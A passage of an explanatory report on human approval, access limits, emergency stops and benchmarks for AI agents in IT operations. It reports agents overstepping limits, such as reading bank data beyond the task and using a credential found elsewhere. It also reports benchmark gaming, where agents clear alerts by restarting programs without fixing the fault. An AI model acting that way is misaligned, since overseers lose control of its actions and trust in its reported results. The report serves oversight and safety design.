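Deng and colleagues also replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting automated steps. Four of the 59 workflows they could compare performed the protected action after a person clicked "Reject". Three of these never checked which answer the person gave. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who looked only for that step would have missed the problem. Operators should run each workflow once with an approval and once with a rejection, then check what changed in the system rather than the log.

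In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose giving only one component the credentials for the external action. Before acting, that component checks the recorded decision against the item under review, the policy version and the path the workflow took. This should stop a workflow that ignores the reviewer's answer, because the workflow cannot act by itself. They tested the design on synthetic workflow plans and 271,035 recorded runs, not in a live service.

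### How often people approve

Reliable execution is of little use if reviewers approve nearly everything without looking. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

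Careful users could also produce those rates. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they were willing to object to some proposals. The difference may arise because users reject plans that solve the wrong problem, while most individual commands are probably routine.

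Many users choose not to be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions.

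Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so careful reading is probably less common than these figures suggest. But 76.6% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

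### Experiments on attention and fatigue

How often a reviewer catches harmful requests is a better measure than how often they approve requests. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about.

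Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model to block risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands.

The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and engineers responsible for a live payment service would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing routine human approval with its own automated check. The drop over a session may partly be because testers who reached 50 requests could have been faster and less careful from the start. Even so, a catch rate below 14% for an obvious danger is very poor. In the cost formula's example, review had to prevent 30% of harm to be worthwhile.

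The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Having a person review every action the check clears may therefore add little protection, at least if they review as these testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Fatigue is one explanation for such results, and another is automation bias, which can affect even an alert reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people stop an agent that tries to do more than they asked. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned goals, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with the trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that most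 of the excessive actions that went ahead did so because a person explicitly approved them. Those actions looked useful, so approving them is a different problem from failing to read an obviously dangerous command.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, 11,429 in all, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience.

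Better code could explain both trends, since it deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. The size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the evidence best. The evidence is suggestive, but a study that also tracked the defects reviewers missed would be more convincing.

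These findings suggest that systems should ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited. In its example, a person is more likely to approve a harmful request when a system refers five hundred actions a day than when it refers five. Each additional request weakens the review of the others. Requiring a second reviewer for every change, as Amazon did for production access after the Kiro incident, could therefore backfire if the reviewers come from the same overworked team.

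### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need to judge a proposal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the process forget how to do it, and they need more than ordinary skill when they take over because something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also noted that people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. She recommended regular hands-on practice or, if that isn't possible, training on simulators.

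Engineers who only approve an agent's changes may lose the skill to judge them. An engineer who has not released a fraud model by hand for two years, for example, may no longer know which test results are suspicious. Reviewers need enough practice to recognize a bad proposal, although Google's engineers, who reject the goal of preserving manual skills that do not scale, are probably right that nobody needs to practise every routine command. Reviewers could diagnose an occasional incident before they see the agent's answer, which would maintain their skill and show how often they disagree with the agent.

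### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval request often consists of a command and a button. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, can look routine no matter what the script contains.

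For the fraud model, a useful request would contain at least the following.

| What the reviewer needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact change | Replace version 11 with version 12 in the payment service, using settings version 8 |
| The predicted effect | On yesterday's payments, version 12 would have blocked 1,400 more than version 11 |
| The evidence | Links to the test results and the record of the training data, in the systems that produced them |
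| The way back | Version 11 stays ready, and switching back takes two minutes, but staff must release wrongly blocked payments by hand |

A dry run simulates a change without making it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that Google's agents use to support dry runs, so that reviewers can see the likely result and blast radius beforehand. The evidence reviewers see should come directly from the monitoring and testing systems, not from the agent's own account.

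*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such information helps. Eighty volunteers, divided equally among four versions of an approval screen, each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice records into a file and asks to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can spot the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

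| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

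The last screen showed the user's original restriction word for word and a one- or two-sentence statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps, with links to the supporting events. It did not indicate whether the action broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organizing it was uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer violations to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, the consequence statement gave no advantage over the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such violations with each screen.

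Better information takes longer to read. Reviewing 100 requests a day would take a person about 27 minutes with the first screen and 55 with the last. The volunteers may also have been unusually alert, because half of their requests were violations. Even with a bare description, they stopped 45% of the violations, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many other ways, but reviewers who rarely see a bad request probably look less carefully for one.

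A well-organized screen may also lead people to trust the summary without checking it. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a display helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. Their monitoring program, which would supply the consequence statements in real use, detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. When it misses a violation, the reviewer might see a clear and reassuring summary of a forbidden action.

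Reviewers also need more options than approving or rejecting an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a database probably does not want it to empty the tables one by one instead. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired.

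### Measuring the quality of review

An operator can measure how well its reviewers catch bad proposals by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. The operator occasionally inserts a proposal it knows is bad and records whether the reviewer rejects it. The test system should never issue permission for the underlying action, so that the proposal can't take effect even if someone approves it. The planted proposals should also resemble the mistakes the operator fears most, because rejecting a command to delete everything doesn't show that a reviewer would spot a wrong settings file.

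Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch planted proposals. If reviewers reject 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 60 rejections out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. Collecting 100 results would take a long time at a realistic rate of one planted proposal in every few hundred. Planting them more often is faster but makes reviewers more suspicious than usual, so the measured rate will be too high. The extra suspicion may be worth having, as long as the team keeps planting proposals after the measurement ends.

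The team must also track how many good proposals reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate. To check their method, Deng and colleagues scored a similar case, an imaginary agent that refused to do anything. It avoided all 100 forbidden actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones.

Other signals are easier to collect. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect some of the changes when one reviewer has approved many in a row, and rotating reviewers so that no one sees too much of the agents' work. They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later appeared. A long run of approvals should prompt an inspection rather than a reprimand, because it may only mean that the agent has done good work.

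### Reviewing designs instead of every change

If attention is so limited, people may have to approve designs and policies instead of individual changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues favor this approach because they expect line-by-line review to fail as AI multiplies the volume of code. Engineers would work with an AI to write detailed specifications, including safety limits, and automated monitoring would track each release as it reached more users.

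The evidence on fatigue supports the first half of this argument. The testers' catch rate fell as requests accumulated, and no interface is likely to keep people as interested after hundreds of requests as they were at the start. Claude Code's users also rejected plans far more often than single commands, so people may judge designs more actively than individual steps.

The main objection to Google's approach is that it moves the final decision on individual changes to machines. An engineer might approve a design for retraining a fraud model weekly and releasing it if accuracy does not fall. The tests and the release program then determine whether each week's model goes live. If one week's model is accurate overall but blocks nearly every payment from one small country, the engineer has no opportunity to refuse it. Automated pipelines already made most release decisions at companies such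 as Meta, but Google's proposal would also remove the person who reads each change before release.

Policies are not necessarily a better use of people's judgement either. In the simulated-day experiment, some participants wrote rules in advance about the kinds of action the agent could take. Salerno and colleagues report that these rules blocked less of the agent's excess than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them one at a time. Google's engineers would presumably write better policies than volunteers supervising a personal assistant, but the result is a reason not to assume that people anticipate more problems than they would notice when reviewing each action.

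Google's approach is reasonable for large numbers of small, reversible changes, where careful individual review is unrealistic. An operator who adopts it should say that machines decide individual changes under a policy set by people, and should keep individual approval for the few changes that could do permanent damage. An approved policy can also become stale, like a single approval. Under Santos-Grueiro's scheme, a standing permission can authorize a change only if the approval service checks that exact change against the permission's recorded scope. If an engineer narrows the policy at 10:10, the release at 10:20 would have to satisfy the new version.

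## Limiting and stopping actions taken without approval

When an agent is allowed to act without approval, the operator's control depends on what the agent can access, how much it can change at once and how quickly someone can stop it. Google has published one of the more detailed designs for such limits. Several large outages, all caused by people or ordinary automation rather than AI, show where similar limits can fail.

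### Identity, access and caps

An agent should have its own identity instead of its developer's. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent with a developer's standing access could bring down services worldwide after one bad prompt. With a separate identity, the operator can give the agent less access than any engineer has, and withdraw it without locking anyone out. CNCF recommends a unique identity for every running copy of an agent, credentials that expire when that copy shuts down, and a fresh check before sensitive actions. It tells operators to "assume every granted permission will eventually be used", because agents explore their options.

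InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes how one team applied these ideas to an agent that diagnoses faults. The agent needs credentials for four or five separate systems, so an attacker who took over its container could reach much of the company's infrastructure. The team therefore runs each investigation as a separate job, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The cluster stops any job that reaches a deadline, which is 15 minutes in the team's example. A simple investigation also stops after eight rounds of forming and testing a hypothesis, and the agent then passes its evidence to a person. The team regrets using one shared identity for all investigations, because separate identities would have shown which investigation used which credential.

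An agent's access also tends to grow. An administrator may widen its permissions during an emergency and forget to narrow them again. To correct this, the team keeps the approved permissions in a reviewed file and has a program restore them whenever the live settings differ.

An agent's permission to change a system deserves the most attention. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found that the vast majority of severe incidents with coding agents occurred in tasks that change a system's state, while read-only tasks were comparatively safe. It also counted 48 incidents of financial loss, mostly because agents ordered more cloud resources than they needed. An agent that can order cloud resources therefore needs a spending limit as well as the right permissions.

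Operators can go further and replace free-form commands with a fixed list of actions, such as restarting a service. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft's Azure cloud business that also caps how often an agent may act and how many devices it may affect at once. Such caps also guard against human error. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that in 2017 an authorized employee following an established procedure mistyped one input and removed more servers than intended. A cap on removals could have limited the damage.

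### A request passes through Google's gateway

Google's agents send their proposed changes to a gateway, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus or the Actuation Agent. Only this gateway carries out the changes.

Suppose an agent finds that one group of machines is returning errors and wants to drain it, which means removing the group from the load balancer, the program that distributes users' requests. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends actions like this because engineers can use them before they fully understand an outage. They suit agents for the same reason, since an agent's diagnosis may be wrong. The request goes through five steps:

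1. The agent chooses draining from a list of tools that the gateway has filtered for it.
2. The gateway fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. A dry run predicts the plan's effects.
4. The gateway checks that the plan concerns an open incident, that it doesn't conflict with an action already in progress, and that the remaining machines have enough capacity. It also enforces a rate limit across all callers.
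5. If the risk is normal, the gateway executes the plan. If the risk is high or production is behaving unusually, the request loses its automatic permission and goes to an engineer.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't specify which failed checks lead to refusal and which to a request for approval. The difference matters because a tired engineer might approve a drain that the other machines cannot absorb. It would be safer to refuse any plan that exceeds capacity and to ask an engineer only about plans that are feasible but risky.

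Under one hypothetical policy, whether a group of machines can be drained without approval depends on the load the other groups would carry. A region has three groups, each able to handle 1,000 requests per second. The gateway drains a group without approval if the other groups would stay below 75% of their capacity, requires an engineer's approval between 75% and 100%, and blocks the drain above 100%.

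| When the agent asks | Requests per second in the region | Load on the remaining machines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 1,200 | 60% | Drain the group |
| 2 p.m. | 1,800 | 90% | Ask an engineer |
| 8 p.m., the regional peak | 2,400 | 120% | Refuse |
| 3 a.m., with another group already drained | 1,200 | 120% | Refuse |

The agent makes the same request each time, so the operator cannot decide once and for all whether draining is safe. The last row shows why the gateway checks for conflicting actions. If two agents each asked to drain a different group at 3 a.m. and the gateway judged each request as if all three groups were running, it would approve both and leave one group to handle everything.

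The result of the capacity check can also become outdated. If an engineer waits until 5 p.m. to approve the 2 p.m. request, when traffic has reached 2,200 requests per second, the remaining machines would run at 110% of capacity. The gateway therefore has to repeat the check just before it acts, as in Santos-Grueiro's scheme for approvals.

### How much the checks help

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), Cai, Yu and colleagues compared several levels of protection. They introduced each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test version of a social network and let a language model or a set of rules attempt repairs. They defined collateral damage as the share of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded.

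| How the system chose and checked repairs | Collateral damage | Recovered within five minutes | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's repair ran immediately | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Hand-written rules, with no model | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| The model chose from five listed actions | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| The same list, with simulation and a risk gate | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

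The fixed list alone cut the damage by almost half. Simulation and human review together produced the further improvement in the last row, but the published results do not show how much each contributed. When Cai and colleagues made the gate stricter, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80% and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. The model was about as capable as GPT-4, so a current one would probably need less correction.

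Their gate also shows how a reasonable-looking rule can go wrong. It gives each action a score:

**score = 1 − (B ÷ B<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − r)**

B is the predicted damage, weighted by how much traffic each affected service carries. B<sub>max</sub> is the damage from the worst action proposed for the same incident, and r measures how easily someone can undo the action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any action that scores at least 0.6 runs without approval.

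Cai and colleagues set r at 0.9 for returning a configuration to an earlier version. That action always scores at least 0.9, so it runs without approval even when the simulation predicts that it would do more damage than any alternative. Draining has an r of 0.2 and runs without approval whenever its predicted damage is at most half that of the worst option, however bad both are. An absolute cap on predicted damage (B) would fix both problems, but it would not help when the diagnosis is wrong, because a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service would still pass.

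### Checking the result and stopping the agents

After Google's gateway acts, it keeps querying the infrastructure to check whether the action worked. AI Operator, the agent that proposed the repair, waits for the alert to clear and investigates again if it doesn't. A cleared alert is incomplete evidence of success, because draining a faulty group ends its errors but may slow the machines that take over its traffic. Malik's system runs health checks after each repair, watches for later deterioration and automatically reverses the change if the checks fail.

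It also has circuit breakers, which remove some of an agent's authority over a type of incident after it fails at that type too often. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Circuit breakers limit repeated mistakes but cannot prevent a disastrous first one.

Google's engineers also have "Red Button" controls that can pause all agents' actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval. Agents that lose this permission can still investigate and make suggestions, which can be useful in a confusing outage. Pausing an action does not undo it, so a group that an agent drained at 7 p.m. would still be unavailable at the 8 p.m. peak unless someone restored it. The controls cover only actions that go through the gateway, so they would not stop an agent that used a credential it had found elsewhere, as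 the PocketOS agent did.

Switching off automation can be enough to end an outage. During AWS's outage in October 2025, an automated system kept removing working machines from service because its health checks were unreliable. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers resolved the connection errors by switching off the automatic removals at 9:36. AWS then decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. Such a limit works from the first minute, without waiting for engineers to intervene, which took almost three hours in this outage.

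In other outages, the harm continued after its cause was stopped. In June 2025, someone at Google added a faulty quota policy that spread worldwide within seconds, according to the company's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The policy crashed Service Control, the program that checks such policies. Cyber Security News reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a "red-button" switch within 40. But when Service Control restarted in one large region, its many copies overloaded their shared database and delayed recovery there.

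Emergency controls need to exist and pass a test before anyone needs them. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes how a Google engineer narrowly averted a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread. It also describes a 2016 YouTube outage in which engineers tried shedding some of the system's load, which did not fix the outage and set off a cascading failure.

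Service Control's crash also shows a risk of routing every change through one gateway. If the gateway fails, agents either stop, which may prolong an outage, or continue without checks. CNCF advises operators to consider in advance what an agent should do when it cannot reach the system that controls its access. Stopping is the better default, as long as engineers can still make repairs without the gateway.

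### When rollback fails

A rollback works only if the old state still exists and nothing depends on the new one. Deleting a database destroys the old state, so the operator has to rely on backups, as PocketOS did.

An agent often cannot undo an action that affects another organization, because it does not control that organization's systems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The usual substitute is a compensating action, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy permitting an outside effect also state how to compensate for it. Some effects, such as the exposure of private data in an email, cannot be adequately compensated for.

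Compensation may also come too late, because other people and programs can see an external change and act on it before anyone detects a problem (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, *Tracking State Footprints*, 2026). If an agent publishes a wrong price, correcting it does not cancel orders customers have already placed. Repeating an action after a crash is also risky, since an agent may pay a supplier twice unless the payment system recognizes the second request as a repeat.

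A rollback can also remove later fixes, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". The older version may need something that no longer exists. Walcer and colleagues describe a payments outage in March 2022 that began when engineers removed a database field. They had already deleted every use of it from the code, but part of the live system was still running an older version that needed it. Rolling back to a version that uses a deleted field would cause the same failure. A change can be easy to reverse in its first few minutes but dangerous to reverse a week later, and a fixed score for reversibility cannot reflect that difference.

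Even a successful repair may not end the harm. In the October 2025 AWS outage, automation erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it could not work through the backlog until engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Customers could not reliably launch new virtual machines until more than 11 hours after the addresses were restored.

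### Whether limits can replace human approval

If limits like Google's worked perfectly, approving each action would add little, especially given how few dangerous commands reviewers caught in Anthropic's experiment. Malik's results support this view for familiar problems. The Azure system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help. It acts unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions has visibly affected customers. But Malik does not report how many incidents the figures cover, and unfamiliar failures still go to engineers.

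The engineers who write the limits can also overlook something, as Google engineers show in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's programs automatically reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, it received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. A safety rule delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object. The program and the delay both worked as designed, but nobody received notice of the coming reduction, so no one knew to object before it took effect and caused a significant outage.

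The article lists four ways an action can be unsafe. A system can fail to act when it should, do the wrong thing, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. A gateway checks only the requests it receives, so it cannot catch a failure to act, such as an agent never draining a failing group. An emergency stop can also be unsafe if it stops a repair too soon.

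Some rules also don't account for where an action takes place. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *SABER* that resetting a database may be routine in development and catastrophic in production, so a list that permits a reset also has to specify which databases it covers. Changes to the rules themselves need review and a gradual release, because a faulty rule can do as much damage as a faulty action, as happened when a rule change set off Google's June 2025 outage.

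Failures are hardest to prevent when every step is permitted. AWS lost DynamoDB's addresses this way. One program wrote plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of another program applied the plans. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy then ran very slowly, and in the meantime a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its older one. The second copy then deleted that plan because it was old, even though it was now in use, and the addresses were lost.

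Requiring a person to approve each step might not have prevented this, because a request to delete an obsolete plan looks routine and a reviewer would probably have accepted it. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have helped, as would repeating the first check at the moment of replacement, but someone would have had to foresee the need for either.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, would judge each action an agent proposes against everything it has done so far, and against what other agents have done where that matters. Ordinary access controls can let an agent read a database and send email, but they usually don't consider the two together, so they miss an agent that reads confidential records and then emails them to an outsider. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and someone would still have to decide which combinations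 of actions to forbid.

Mraz and colleagues handle conflicts between agents by recording what each one reads and writes. If one agent changes something that another reads or writes, the system must run their tasks one after the other. They tested this on a software change that several agents worked on at once. Running tasks in parallel saved about 40% of the time compared with running them one by one, but agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had deleted. After the planning agent saw the failed plan and added the missing dependencies, the work succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks in sequence. However, the planner found those dependencies only after a failure, and a failure in production can do harm. An agent's reads are also hard to predict, because it chooses what to read as it works.

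Limits can therefore reasonably replace approval only when an action's possible damage is firmly capped and the operator has tested reversing it. Neither limits nor step-by-step approval reliably catches a harmful sequence of actions. Operators also need people who can repair what the automation breaks. After the deletion at AWS, none of the three copies could apply another plan, and engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

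## Testing whether an agent is ready for more authority

Before letting an agent act without approval, an operator needs to know how often the agent's repairs would work. Many published scores measure something easier, such as whether the agent names the right cause or writes a command that runs.

### From a diagnosis to a recovered system

Suppose an online shop's checkout fails because a new release opens database connections and never closes them. An agent concludes the database lacks capacity and adds a second server.

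| Result | What happens at the shop | How a test can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible diagnosis | The agent blames a lack of capacity, which fits the error messages | An expert compares the answer with the known cause |
| Valid action | The request for a second server is well formed and within the agent's permissions | A policy program evaluates the request |
| Completed action | The second server starts | The test reads the cluster's status |
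| Recovered system | Checkout works for 20 minutes, until the release uses up the new server's connections too | A program keeps placing test orders for an hour |

A test that didn't check the diagnosis and ended after ten minutes would record a complete success. Most of the studies Wu and colleagues reviewed measure the quality of a model's output or decision, and fewer check whether the system recovered. The evidence from live services is mostly about diagnosis and other support for human decisions, while tests of repairs take place in controlled environments.

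A repair plan can run to completion without the system recovering. AIM, which Sarda, Ji and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a provider-hosted large language model to summarize alerts and write repair plans in the form of playbooks. *MicroRemed* (2025) describes a common type of playbook, a script that lists the tasks an automation program should perform and the machines it should perform them on. According to Wu and colleagues, AIM is designed to keep a person in the loop and was tested in a controlled environment.

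Part of the gap between completion and recovery may exist because a repair can require several tasks to finish. If a repair needed four tasks and each had an independent 71.9% chance of finishing, all four would finish only 27% of the time. But a playbook can also finish every task and repair the wrong thing. The two percentages don't show which happened more often. More reliable tools would help tasks finish, but preventing wrong repairs would take a better diagnosis.

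### Repair benchmarks in 2026

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in running cloud software. A program introduces a fault, and the agent has 30 minutes to find and repair it. Another program then probes the live system to check whether it has recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the diagnosis, which could slightly favour agents that run on the same model. Each agent tried every problem three times.

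| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | System repaired | Both in the same run | Both, with unrelated disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The tested version of GPT-5.4 dates from 5 March 2026, and the other models are about as old. Developers have since released stronger models, so current agents probably do better. Stratus was the only one of the three agents designed for this kind of work. It can undo a failed repair and try again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate.

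The last column is the best guide to performance in production, where harmless anomalies are common. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were investigating.

Stratus with Sonnet repaired 62% of the systems it had misdiagnosed. Sometimes it recognized a symptom and applied a repair that usually works, and sometimes it tried something else when the failure persisted. A wrong first diagnosis is therefore not always a reason to withhold authority. But Stratus needed an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. In production, each extra attempt changes a system that is already failing, so an operator should also measure the damage that failed attempts cause.

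Thirteen problems involved kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and failures that persist after their trigger has gone. Without disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks. In one case, a disk returned occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

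Results for such a small group are imprecise. Claude Code's score on the 13 problems rose from 11 successes in 39 runs to 19 in 39 (48.7%) when the disturbances were present, although disturbances should make the work harder. Chance probably explains much of the difference.

A benchmark can also reward an agent for hiding the problem. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. In some benchmarks, the agent can find the program that causes the fault and switch it off. SREGym hides that program and checks the system itself instead of the alert. An operator who builds a private test needs the same precautions, particularly if agents in production also get credit for cleared alerts.

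Scores are very different on tests that cover less of the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on a set of reliability engineering questions from Rootly, which is building its own AI for incident response. The same model diagnosed and repaired at most 60.7% of SREGym's problems. On ITBench-AA, which scores diagnosis but not repair, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 27 May that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%. Models lose points on ITBench-AA for naming extra causes alongside the right one, so an agent can't score well by listing every suspicious component. Because scores depend so heavily on the faults and the marking rules, none of these figures can be used to estimate how an agent would perform on an operator's own services.

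### Google's evaluation procedure

Google tests its agents on its own past incidents. When engineers resolve an outage, their chat messages, notes and typed commands record how they did it. An AI system turns these records into a timeline of the hypotheses the engineers considered, the tools they used and the actions they took. The timelines provide the expected answers for the tests.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the answers into gold, silver and bronze labels. Human experts verify the gold labels. Programs generate the silver labels, and Google calibrates its confidence in them against the gold labels and requires a minimum quality. Programs also generate the bronze labels, using rules of thumb.

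Verifying labels is tedious, so Google builds it into incident work. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests which repairs the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. This is a sensible way to collect labels, but tired people approve suggestions too easily. If the software suggests the wrong version number and the engineer accepts it, the mistake becomes a gold label, which later tests treat as correct. Asking some engineers to enter the repair without seeing a suggestion would show how often this happens.

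Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the agent's reasoning and use of tools. A fixed grading script checks whether the proposed repair exactly matches the gold label, which records the engineer's repair. If the engineer rolled a program back to version 41, the answers "roll back" and "roll back to version 40" are both wrong, even if version 40 would also have ended the outage. The strict rule makes sense for an agent that may act alone, because nobody would be there to turn a vague suggestion into a command. But it will reject some good repairs and reward an agent for copying an engineer's poor choice. A match is also only indirect evidence that the repair would work, because the agent's repair never runs.

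Google reports the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and recall is the share of required repairs that the agent proposes. The table shows two hypothetical agents tested on 100 incidents that each needed one repair.

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs proposed | 50 | 100 |
| Correct repairs | 45 | 70 |
| Precision | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
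| Recall | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Wrong repairs if it acts alone | 5 | 30 |

The eager agent may be more useful as an adviser, since engineers can discard its bad suggestions. The cautious agent is usually the better candidate for acting alone because it makes only five wrong changes, though people have to spend time on the 50 incidents it leaves to them.

Faulty labels can distort both measures, so Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish observed precision from true precision. Google chooses a varied sample of incidents for experts to check and uses the results to correct for errors in the automatic labels. Suppose an agent's proposals match the automatic labels in 900 of 1,000 incidents, an observed precision of 90%. Experts then check 50 of the matches and 50 of the mismatches. They find that 5 of the matches were wrong, because the label and the agent had made the same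 mistake, and that 20 of the mismatches were actually correct. The estimated number of correct proposals is

**900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 850**

so true precision is about 85%. That estimate is itself rough. With only 50 matches checked, the share that is wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, which alone would put true precision between about 75% and 90%. If Google's engineers and agents share a source of error, such as an outdated manual, even the experts may not notice it.

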